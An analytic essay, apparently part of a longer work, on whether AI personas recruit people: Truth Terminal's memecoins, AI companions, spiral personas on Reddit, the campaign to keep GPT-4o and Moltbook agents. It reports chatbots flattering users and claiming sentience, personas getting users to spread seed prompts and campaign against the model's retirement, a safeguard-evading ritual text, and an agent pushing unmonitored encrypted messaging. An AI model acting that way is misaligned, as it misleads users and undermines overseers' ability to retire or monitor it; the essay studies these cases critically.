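Pirate Wires reports that after GOAT's success, "a mix of scammers and fans" made thousands of memecoins in Truth Terminal's honour. Most went nowhere and are now largely forgotten, so it would be survivorship bias to conclude from GOAT and Fartcoin alone that the bot could make any token valuable.

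Most memecoins fail. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) examined tokens issued on pump.fun between October and December 2024, the period in which GOAT rose and peaked. Even on the best day, fewer than 2 per cent graduated. Graduation also requires only a small market capitalisation. In the worked example above, a token with a market capitalisation of $57,500 has sold nearly 800 million of its billion units, but its market capitalisation would have to grow more than 17,000-fold to reach $1 billion.

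The exact rates are uncertain. Kamat points out that pump.fun does not send analysts a record of each graduation, so they must reconstruct outcomes from other data. In his study of launches in May and June 2026, patterns from one part of the period did not predict results in another. A figure from late 2024 may therefore not apply to tokens launched today, but neither problem suggests that most memecoins succeed.

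Tokens connected with AI have not done much better:

- *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) collected 1,837 AI tokens listed on CoinGecko and had to remove 545, or 30 per cent, because they had no market capitalisation on the cutoff date. Many failed tokens never get a listing, so the true share of failures is probably much higher.
- *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) looked at 13 AI agent projects with listed tokens. A single one, Virtuals Protocol, accounted for about 90 per cent of their combined value, and most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.
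- *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found that holders of tokens tied to AI investment agents had lost $191.7 million in total, after their combined gains had peaked at $2.4 billion. The top 1 per cent of profitable wallets took 81.4 per cent of all gains, and the tokens had fallen by 93 per cent on average from their highs.

Investment agents are a different product from a joke account, so the losses of GOAT's holders may have followed a different pattern. The studies agree, however, that an AI label does not protect a token from collapse, and that a few early winners can make a whole category look profitable.

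But survivorship is only part of the explanation. Suppose one memecoin in 100,000 ever reaches $1 billion and people made 5,000 tokens around Truth Terminal. If the connection with the bot made no difference, we would expect 0.05 of those tokens to reach $1 billion, but two did. The one in 100,000 is a guess, and the two successes weren't independent, since GOAT's rise helped Fartcoin. Even so, pure luck is a poor explanation for both. Something about this account and its audience made a huge success more likely, though it remained very unlikely for any particular token.

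### What the participants wanted

Nobody seems to have surveyed the buyers of GOAT. *Measuring Memecoin Fragility* (2025) summarises research on memecoin investors in general, whose motives are a mix of hope for profit, entertainment and a taste for gambling. One person can have all three motives, so the groups in the table overlap.

| Motive | Behaviour that suggests it | Evidence for the size of the group |
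|---|---|---|
| Profit | Quick trades, constant tagging, gifts to the wallet | Heavy trading, but no count of people |
| Entertainment | Jokes, reposts, small bets | Thousands of followers before GOAT, but no count |
| Curiosity | Testing the bot, searching the old conversations | Anecdotes only |
| Belief in the AI | Buying because an AI is behind the token | GOAT's fall after a spelling mistake, but no count |
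| Wish to help | Money or work for the project | A few named people |

Profit is the audience motive with the best support. On 24 October 2024, CoinDesk reported more than $480 million of GOAT trades within 24 hours, about 60 per cent of the token's market capitalisation. People who buy something to support a cause don't usually resell it so fast. But trading volume can be misleading. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of 34,988 tokens, describes how creators and early investors simulate activity to attract buyers, and a few very active traders can also produce a large volume through genuine trades.

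The number of holders isn't a good measure of enthusiasm either. More than 39,000 wallets held GOAT on 24 October 2024. By April 2026 the number had risen to 75,900, although the price had fallen by almost 99 per cent from its peak. Many owners may not have bothered to sell. One person can also own several wallets, which makes the concentration of ownership hard to judge. Blockworks reported that the ten largest holders had only about 10 per cent of all GOAT. That is an unusually even distribution for a memecoin, if they were ten different holders.

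Belief that an AI wrote the posts affected the price of GOAT, which fell by nearly 60 per cent when a typing error made traders suspect a human author. But a trader who did not care who wrote the posts could still have sold that day because he expected others to care. Analysts at K33 Research, quoted by CoinDesk, advised clients to ignore the philosophy and treat AI memecoins "like any other memecoin". A trader known as arndxt_xo described AI agents as creators of "digital cults", but he was also betting "big" on GOAT. He stood to gain if others believed this, so his statement is weak evidence that he believed it himself.

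A survey could separate some of these motives. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) includes a questionnaire for fans of Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams video. Fans who have paid can give their reasons, with separate options for affection for the character, support for its developer, testing the AI's response and rewarding a funny moment. The same questions, put to Truth Terminal's donors in 2024, could have shown whether they were paying for the model, for Ayrey or for a good joke. By now, whether they made money would probably affect many donors' memories of their motives.

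### Greed as a means of recruitment

One objection to this analysis is that people who join out of greed should still count as recruits. Armies pay their soldiers and swindlers rely on their victims' greed, yet we still say they win people over. CoinDesk opened its first report on GOAT by saying a bot had persuaded people to put millions into a token. The bot's account also appealed to greed explicitly, promising in one post to use its power "to make you all rich".

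The objection is right about motives, since the definition of recruitment doesn't exclude greedy people. But most buyers might have spent the money on memecoins anyway. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into GOAT, and 90 of them would otherwise have bought a different memecoin that night. The persona then recruited at most ten of them and diverted $90,000 from other tokens. Diverting money is still a kind of influence, and it could be valuable to a persona that owned a lot of GOAT. But it is much easier to redirect people who are already looking for something to buy than to persuade people who are not. The real proportions for GOAT are unknown.

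Truth Terminal also lacked an employer's power to stop paying people who do something else, because it paid its traders nothing. Their profits came from later buyers, and the account could neither guarantee those profits nor withhold them from anyone in particular. When the price fell, it had no other way to keep people interested in the token. A buyer's money also went to the seller of the token, so the persona benefited only indirectly, through publicity for its gospel and a higher price for the tokens in its wallet.

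The audience also influenced the account. Holders wanted it to advertise what they owned, and they got it to do so by flattering, tagging and threatening it. With RUSSELL, a trader seems to have used the bot for about three minutes and then sold. If recruitment means getting someone to act for your purposes by appealing to their weaknesses, traders recruited Truth Terminal at least as successfully as it recruited them. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* quotes Ayrey's view that the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". On that description, the incentive came from the coin and would have worked for any meme that traders owned a share of.

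The objection probably holds for some people, such as those who had never bought a memecoin before finding the account and lost money because they trusted its promises, but nobody has counted them. People who give their time with no obvious chance of profit are more plausible recruits, and Truth Terminal has some. Pirate Wires describes people with backgrounds in AI consciousness research, child development and dream analysis who talk to the model in a forum run by Ayrey's lab, but does not say how many there are or how they got there. In the one case where the article mentions how someone might join, Ayrey was recruiting.

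## Chatbot devotees, who are operator and audience at once

Other people devote months to a chatbot without an operator like Ayrey to recruit them or a token to trade. They post its writings, build software for it or campaign to stop its maker from retiring it. No publisher selects the model's best lines for them, so their cases are a better test of whether a persona can motivate people without a publisher's help.

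A chatbot user does most of what Ayrey and Truth Terminal's followers did between them. She writes the prompts, and often a description of the character she wants. She can ask for another answer if she dislikes the first, or drop a conversation that goes badly and return to an older one. She also reads the text she helped select and, if it convinces her, acts on it. Her reaction then becomes part of the next prompt.

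The company behind the chatbot is a second, more distant operator. It trains the model, decides what the software remembers and can replace the model overnight. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives examples from the history of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a particular one. Decisions like these affect many conversations at once, whereas Ayrey could decide on a single post.

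### Companions that act while the user is away

Some users take on even more of the operator's work. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) studied AI companions with long-term memory, tools such as web search, and timers that let them act without a message from the user. The researchers first inspected the code and prompts of twelve public software projects without running them, so this part of the study covers what the programs allow rather than how they behave in use. Four of the projects were companions, four were assistants with similar mechanisms, one was presented as both, and three were components for other systems.

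Many of these systems have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the model when the user has sent nothing. Assistants tend to use this idle time to tidy their records about the user. In a companion called pulse, the model can explore, make something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the software saves a short note that the model receives at later heartbeats, so the companion may later mention having rested. In another companion project, dylan-heartbeat, whatever the model writes goes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a marker for silence. A "thinking of you" message from such a program may therefore result from a developer's default.

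For the second part, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37, found through public posts on a social media platform. All ten had built or modified a companion based on a general-purpose model, and nine described it as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience when they started. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered what the women had configured, why they had changed it and how they understood behaviour that surprised them.

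Feng and colleagues found that participants saw their companion's autonomy in the choices that the configuration left to the model. One participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her deeply. When the interviewers asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she replied that the waking was programmed, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

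P10 is right that she had not told the companion to look up the school, but she had supplied the timer, the search tool and the remark about the school. Rerunning the same wake-up a hundred times would show how much the model added. If the companion looked up the school in 70 of the runs, the search was a likely result of what P10 had given it. If it did so only once, she had happened to see a rare outcome. She might have been equally moved in either case, so her reaction isn't evidence of how likely the search was.

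The interviews count against the idea that only people who don't understand the technology become devoted to it. P1 and P2 both knew they were talking to a program. P1 said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that her companion felt like a being with a soul. P2 valued her companion's independent personality while accepting that it might be simulated.

It is less clear whether the companions recruited them. P10 did exhausting work to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. The companion used the tool only a few times, but she didn't regret the effort. This was a real sacrifice, but in her account she was the one who wanted the companion to have a life of its own, and she doesn't mention a request from it. P3 comes closer to the definition. Her companion complained that her instructions were too controlling, and she deleted many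 of them at its "strong suggestion". She acted on an aim the persona had stated, though deleting text took little effort and she had already been reading about how other users treated their companions.

The women also kept authority over what their companions were allowed to do. After P1's companion altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she took away its permission to edit anything. P6 let hers act freely, except that she had to confirm any spending.

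### Spiral personas on Reddit

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people who did far more in public. She looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for users who seemed to be acting on behalf of a chatbot. She did this by hand to avoid giving an AI the chance to sabotage the search. She gives no total for the accounts that fit the pattern.

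In a typical case, a user of GPT-4o reported in April 2025 that the chatbot had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto it had written. A joint project followed in June, and by July the AI was writing nearly all of the account's comments. Lopez says the timing varied a lot and that she put the phases in this order partly to tell the story.

The projects served the personas fairly directly. Users spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail for it to continue on another model. Some ran forums and websites, wrote manifestos for future models to learn from, or campaigned for AI rights. The texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion and consciousness, and often contained alchemical symbols, especially triangles.

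If Lopez's account is accurate, these users fit the description of recruits better than most buyers of GOAT do. They worked for weeks towards aims the personas stated, with no prospect of profit, and she judges from their earlier posts that most were not the sort of people to start such projects. She calls most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs, but she thinks the personas' behaviour most likely emerged without a plan.

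One reader of the essay objected that the users' behaviour would be quite ordinary if they believed that a sentient being needed their help. On this view they were misguided altruists, and a study of the texts alone would miss the belief that made people spread them. Lopez answered that the AI had also encouraged an inflated sense of their own importance, and that a parasite's host can be willing. Still, if belief in a sentient AI was the main reason people spread the texts, the chatbot's share of the credit depends heavily on whether it instilled that belief or the user already held it. Lopez lists an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors of such cases, so some users probably held much of the belief beforehand.

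### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model permanently, and it did so on 13 February.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, written by only 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them and found attachment to the model as a companion in about 27 per cent and dependence on it for work or other practical purposes in about 13 per cent. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Many others objected to losing a choice. About half (16) of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users'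 rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the posts with little or no such language. Thirty-one posts are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that some people were protesting against how OpenAI treated its customers.

Wu covers a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Of the posts that were clear enough to analyse, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes.

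| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a post could have two reasons. They are shares of posts, not people, and the average account posted about ten times, so a small number of very active users could have shaped the result. Wu's checks on the sorting were still preliminary and compared the judgments of one human coder and five models on 200 posts.

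Lopez suspects that the first campaign was more than luck for GPT-4o and warns that future models will know the tactic works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a similar warning from another researcher, that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without any request from the model, because people want to keep what they have grown attached to. Customers could also campaign for a discontinued soft drink, which can't ask for anything. But recruitment also requires that the persona stated the aim and made the difference, and neither Wu nor Lai counted the users whose chatbot had asked them to protest.

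Most of the demands Wu counted were directed at OpenAI. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called on the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent wanted access to the model. Only 12 per cent raised the rights and welfare of humans or AI, and Wu doesn't separate the two. Later events also weaken Lopez's warning, because OpenAI went ahead with the retirement in February 2026 even though posting peaked around that time.

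### Four explanations for the same spirals

Users who apparently had no contact with one another reported similar awakenings and posted similar symbols. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A tendency in the model | The themes appear in private chats of users who never saw them elsewhere, even after neutral prompts |
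| The user's own steering | The themes follow the user's interests, and one user gets similar personas from different models |
| Design choices such as flattery and memory | Cases rise or fall when the company changes these features |
| Copying between users | Phrases and symbols appear in one place first, then among people who had seen them there |

The best evidence for a tendency in the model comes from users' complaints. Lopez found people who had reached insights with their own AI, were upset to see others posting the same insights, and thought somebody had leaked or stolen them. People who had knowingly copied a text would have little reason to complain. Other models show related tendencies. The Claude conversations behind Truth Terminal drifted into mysticism months before GPT-4o existed. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that texts a model had refined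 to spread among AI agents often turned to consciousness, persistence and "resonance", largely regardless of their subject.

Lopez also traces the vast majority of her cases to GPT-4o, but that alone is weaker evidence than it seems. She cites an estimate that GPT-4o answered 65 per cent of ChatGPT queries at the time, so it would appear in many of her cases even if it were no more prone to spirals than other models.

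Complete chat logs show the user's steering most clearly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. One of these users asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the text into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a kind of symbolic consciousness. Prompting a chatbot for a mystical character tends to produce one, but this user could have seen the result as a discovery.

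Lopez reports similar steering. In the few transcripts she found, users had often begun with a seed. She tried several seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind, although the communities considered that model much less prone to awakenings. She also noticed that personas hostile to spiralism seemed to mirror their users' opinions. But steering does not explain why people with different interests ended up with the same alchemical triangles, unless they started from the same prompts.

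Flattery could help any of these beliefs grow. Moore and colleagues found signs of it in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages, and 21.2 per cent of those messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. A flattering chatbot can mislead a user with true statements alone. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has made a great discovery. The chatbot mentions five true facts, each of which an impartial adviser would be twice as likely to mention if she were right. If she takes the chatbot to be impartial, her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent. But the chatbot picked those facts to please her, so they should hardly have changed her mind.

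*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this problem with a formal model of an ideally rational user. In the model, false beliefs could still spiral when the chatbot was restricted to facts or when the user knew it might be flattering her. Combining the two conditions made catastrophic spirals less common but did not eliminate them. The model shows that flattery can cause such spirals even in a careful reasoner, but it doesn't show how often flattery caused them in real conversations.

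The timing of the Reddit cases also suggests that a design choice played a part, though probably not the memory feature. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025. The number of cases then jumped at the start of April. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, and an especially flattering version came out at the end of the month, but both changes came too late to have started the jump. She therefore suspects an update of 27 March. Her dates come from users' posts, not a count of their conversations, so they may be off by weeks. An update can also change the model itself. In that case, the "tendency in the model" is also a "design choice", and the company deserves part of the credit that users give to the persona.

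Copying certainly happened, because seeds and spores exist for that purpose, and *Persona Parasitology* describes the personas spreading through them between users and between models. If copying were the main cause, cases should have increased gradually from the first ones, as in an epidemic, whereas an update would produce many cases at once among unconnected people. Lopez's description of a trickle followed by a sudden burst fits an update somewhat better, but without daily counts it could also be the steep part of an epidemic. The complaints about stolen insights don't rule out copying, since a user may have forgotten reading a phrase, or may have pasted in a seed without knowing where its ideas came from. Lopez leaves the question open for one of her most striking examples, the word "ache", which many personas used for their lack of continuity between chats.

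Private logs that predate the first public post about spirals would be the most useful evidence. If the symbols were already common in those logs, copying could not have been the original cause. The explanations can also work together. A seed spreads only if models readily play the part it describes, and a user who hopes for an awakening is more likely to try a seed.

### How much curation can explain

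These cases are the best evidence against the view that human selection explains everything. Readers of Truth Terminal saw what Ayrey approved, but most chatbot users read each answer as it comes. The logs that Moore and colleagues analysed also include the ordinary messages that a collection of screenshots would leave out. They found flattery in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages, which cannot be explained by picking out a few remarkable ones.

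Users can still curate by asking for new answers, but they face the same limit as Ayrey did when choosing among drafts. Even if the 19 users had chosen from four drafts each time and picked a claim of sentience whenever one appeared, more than 5 per cent of all the drafts must have contained one. The preceding conversations would explain part of that rate.

Selection also operates across users. Lopez estimates that GPT-4o took part in about 15.8 billion chats between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If only one chat in ten million had produced a spiral persona by chance, there would have been about 1,580 of them. Those users would have had something to post on Reddit and everyone else would not, so the forum would consist almost entirely of striking cases even if nobody curated it. Recurrence across users therefore shows that the model could produce this character more than once, but not that the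 character was common.

The way researchers find cases adds to the problem. Lopez treats alchemical triangles as a good sign of a spiral persona, so the cases she recognised by them all have triangles. Moore and colleagues recruited through a support group and a survey about harmful chatbots, then excluded logs without signs of delusion. Every remaining user showed delusional thinking because the study required it. Feng and colleagues invited only people who already had a lasting relationship with an AI companion. Users who were glad to see GPT-4o go had no reason to post under #keep4o.

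None of these samples has a usable denominator. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to about one user in 30,000. The true share who objected must be higher, because many objectors don't use X or never posted, but nobody knows how much higher.

The lack of a comparison group makes it even harder to identify causes. If 80 per cent of chatbots' messages to people who come to no harm are also flattering, flattery may be necessary for a delusion but can't explain why these 19 people developed one. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue for much longer after a declaration of love or friendship. They point out that such declarations might keep people talking, or that people who talk for a long time might be more likely to reach that subject. Separating these explanations would require a random sample of users,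 including those who lost interest, or an experiment that changes what the chatbot says.

One documented case is enough to show that a person can make sacrifices for a persona without a publisher choosing its words, and P10's email tool is a modest example. Because researchers chose people to whom this had already happened, we can't use their cases to estimate how often it happens or how often the persona's own words are the reason.

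## Agents that post and write to strangers: the 2026 cases

People who become devoted to a chatbot have usually started the conversation themselves, but in 2026 AI agents began contacting people who had not asked to hear from them. An agent here is a language model with tools such as a web browser or an email account, running in software that lets it take many steps without a person approving each one. One agent sent more than 2,000 emails, mostly to researchers, and many others asked strangers for $20. Tens of thousands more posted on a forum for agents, where they seemed to found a religion and turn against humans. Most of the operators were anonymous, so observers had to infer from the agents' output how much the operators had done.

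### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The forum's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. An operator describes the agent's personality in one file, SOUL.md, and a second file, SKILL.md, explains how to use a particular website. As in some AI companions, a heartbeat timer starts the agent at regular intervals. The model then reads what is new on the site, decides whether to post or comment, and stops until the next heartbeat.

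The forum, Moltbook, opened in late January 2026 and looks like Reddit, but humans can't post there directly. According to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), the site creates an agent automatically when a person registers, and the person claims it with a post on X. Many people never configured their agents, so registrations are a poor measure of activity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, while *Form Without Function* (2026) found only 120,811 that posted between 27 January and 9 March.

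Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, preaching a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos on the end of humanity. Screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists several reasons to doubt this. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and calculated that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared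 on the site.

### Li's test of posting times

Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, tried to use the heartbeat timer to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. The second version of the study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days.

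Li measures the evenness of an agent's posting with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the CoV is about 0.02. Gaps of 2, 90, 5 and 23 minutes also have a mean of 30, but their standard deviation is about 36, so the CoV is about 1.2. Random posting, with the same chance of a post in every minute, gives a CoV of about 1.

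| CoV | Li's category | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats the first two categories as autonomous and the last two as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous, which is the study's best-known figure, and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. The other 46,094 agents posted too rarely to be tested, so the 1,510 classed as autonomous make up only 2.7 per cent of all agents in the data.

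### Timing and authorship

The CoV describes when an agent posts. Whether the agent or its operator is responsible for a post depends on what the operator told the agent to do, which can vary independently of the timing.

| | Operator dictates the content | Operator leaves the content open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular posting | "Preach this religion every four hours" | "Look in every four hours and post what you like" |
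| Irregular posting | Operator sends the agent a text whenever inspiration strikes | Operator starts the agent at odd times and tells it to have fun |

Li's test can separate the two rows, but the dispute about Moltbook is over the columns. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see the prompts that configure the agents. Li had no posts of known authorship to check the classification against, and concedes that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

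In Li's data, agents with regular timing wrote 64 per cent of a cluster of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint", a scheme for creating crypto tokens. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 136 agent names posted an identical block of CLAW code 2,411 times, and calls this the largest coordinated operation on the site. If the two findings concern the same scheme, as the name suggests, many of the agents that Li's test classifies as autonomous were repeating text that somebody had given them.

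Irregular timing is just as ambiguous, even for an agent with a perfect heartbeat. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The CoV of its gaps is then:

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.71, which puts it in the mixed category. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous, so the test doesn't count more selective agents as autonomous. This formula never gives a CoV above 1, but an agent that posts in bursts can have a higher one. If it publishes three posts a minute apart at every heartbeat, the gaps are 1, 1 and 238 minutes, and the CoV is 1.4. Li would call this agent human-influenced although no human had intervened.

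The regular agents also posted too often to have been following the standard heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits, or at most six visits a day, but the median agent in Li's autonomous categories posted 11.3 times a day. Posting several times per visit would have made the gaps between posts uneven, so many of these agents were probably running on some other schedule, which a person must have set.

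### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li's main evidence for the method comes from an unplanned outage. The security flaw forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and every agent needed new login credentials when the site returned on 3 February. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that agents controlled by a person came back first, as expected if the method works.

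But an agent could return only after a person had renewed its credentials. The order of return therefore shows which operators were paying attention, and an attentive operator may still let the agent write without direction. Li also interprets the restart in two incompatible ways. In one passage, Li says that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did, and offers this to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February.

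Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the study are about 68 hours apart. The 36.9 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8 per cent of classified agents whose CoV was above 1. Li did the project in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

The shutdown may also have distorted the measure Li used it to validate. Li reports removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the long gap that the shutdown caused. An agent that posted every four hours for two weeks, except during the shutdown, would have 66 gaps of four hours and one of 68. Its CoV would be about 1.6, so Li would classify it as irregular even though it was one of the most regular agents on the site. Agents that posted before the shutdown and returned soon after it would have such a gap, while agents that joined later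 would not. If Li left these gaps in, they could explain part of the difference between the early returners and everyone else.

In the window covering the last days before the shutdown, only 9.2 per cent of agents counted as autonomous, so irregular posting was common even without the long gap. But the estimate ranges from 9 to 48 per cent depending on the days chosen, so it gives little support to any single figure for the whole site.

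### Where the viral stories came from

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. For each, Li found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked the timing of the agent that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
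| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, which Li calls the study's most consequential finding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the first agents had a known timing category. If 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous and they are as likely as any others to start a viral theme, the chance that none of the four would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent.

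The keywords are also broad, so an agent that used one early did not necessarily start the craze. They include "existence" and "awareness", and the first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

The falls in prevalence don't identify human authors either. Li treats a fall of more than half as a sign that people had been keeping a theme going. But talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the suggested topics in SKILL.md, fell further than Crustafarianism did. Themes could also have declined because the novelty wore off or different agents came back after the restart.

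Li also points to the style of Crustafarianism's founding post, which announced that "63 Prophet seats remain". Li considers this absurd precision typical of a human author. This is weak evidence, because Claude had written equally absurd scripture for the Goatse Gospel two years earlier.

The evidence that people manufactured attention for some posts is much stronger. Zhang and colleagues list the site's four highest-scoring posts, all about nuclear war, awakening or autonomy. The top post received 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for each of the 27,269 agents in their data. Another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Three of the four posts came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan. Li found that these three and a fourth account produced 32.4 per cent of all comments in the study's first period, nearly all on a single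 day. When accounts from this group commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single author. Whoever wrote the posts, the scores that made agents appear to be rallying against humanity did not measure how many agents held those views.

### A spontaneous society with little conversation

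Zhang and colleagues used similar data, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days, but concluded that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They based this on keyword counts, including 99,952 mentions of governance and 19,988 of religion. These counts show that agents wrote about the subjects, but not whether operators had asked them to. Crustafarianism, one of the religions, had its own forum section with only 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

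Zhang and colleagues are more convincing on how little the agents interacted. Direct replies to posts made up 88.8 per cent of comments, and no exchange went more than four levels deep. Just over half of the comments were exact duplicates of a template. When one agent replied to another, the second replied back in 4.1 per cent of cases. Li's figure is 1.1 per cent, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. Posts hostile to humans were also rare, at 646 compared with 13,644 friendly ones.

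They also found that 13.7 per cent of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, and that activity rose and fell with business hours in Europe and North America. They take this daily rhythm as evidence that people ran most agents interactively. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes the rise during business hours as modest and also attributes it to the people who start the sessions. But an operator who switches off a computer at night would produce the same rhythm even if the agent chose every post itself.

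In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after the first weekend, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether the posts had real causes and effects outside the site. For example, he asked whether an agent that complained about its work actually had that work, and whether members of a religion that banned tool use on the Sabbath stopped using tools. He found hardly any such effects and concluded that Moltbook was "not too real yet". Agents constantly started projects and abandoned almost all of them, mainly, he thought, because the models of the time couldn't sustain long tasks. He expected this to change as models improved.

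He also searched for the prompts, but only four people or agents had said anything about theirs, and most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". An operator who writes such a prompt sets the aim and leaves the method to the model, so a post about a lobster god could be attributed to the operator in one sense and to the model in another. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it had happened "while I slept". Alexander doubted this and suspected that the owner had guided the agent directly or given it a standing instruction to keep working on the religion, but he had no proof. Li's timing data can't settle the matter, because an agent can carry out a detailed instruction while its owner sleeps.

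Some agents were plainly working for their operators. An agent called Eudaemon_0 alarmed human observers by campaigning for private, encrypted messaging between agents. Alexander discovered that Eudaemon_0's operator had built the messaging app it was recommending.

He said that a strike by the agents, even a small one, would have counted as a real effect and changed his mind. A few agents had provisionally called one for 1 March. Daily posts fell by half after that date, but *Form Without Function* attributes the drop to the platform's redesign of the heartbeat. An observer who knew only about the strike call and the drop might have credited the agents instead.

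Alexander also noticed that a faith called Emergence resembled the spiral personas that Adele Lopez had found on Reddit, but had no human partner. No chatbot user was steering these agents message by message, so the resemblance is some evidence that the tendency comes from the models. Hidden prompts and copying between agents could also explain the resemblance.

Even if agents founded Crustafarianism unprompted, its prophets would not count as recruits, because they were other agents and recruitment requires a person who makes a sacrifice. The people most likely to have made one were buyers of the memecoins that appeared around the site, and they had the same mix of motives as GOAT buyers.

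### ColonistOne's letters

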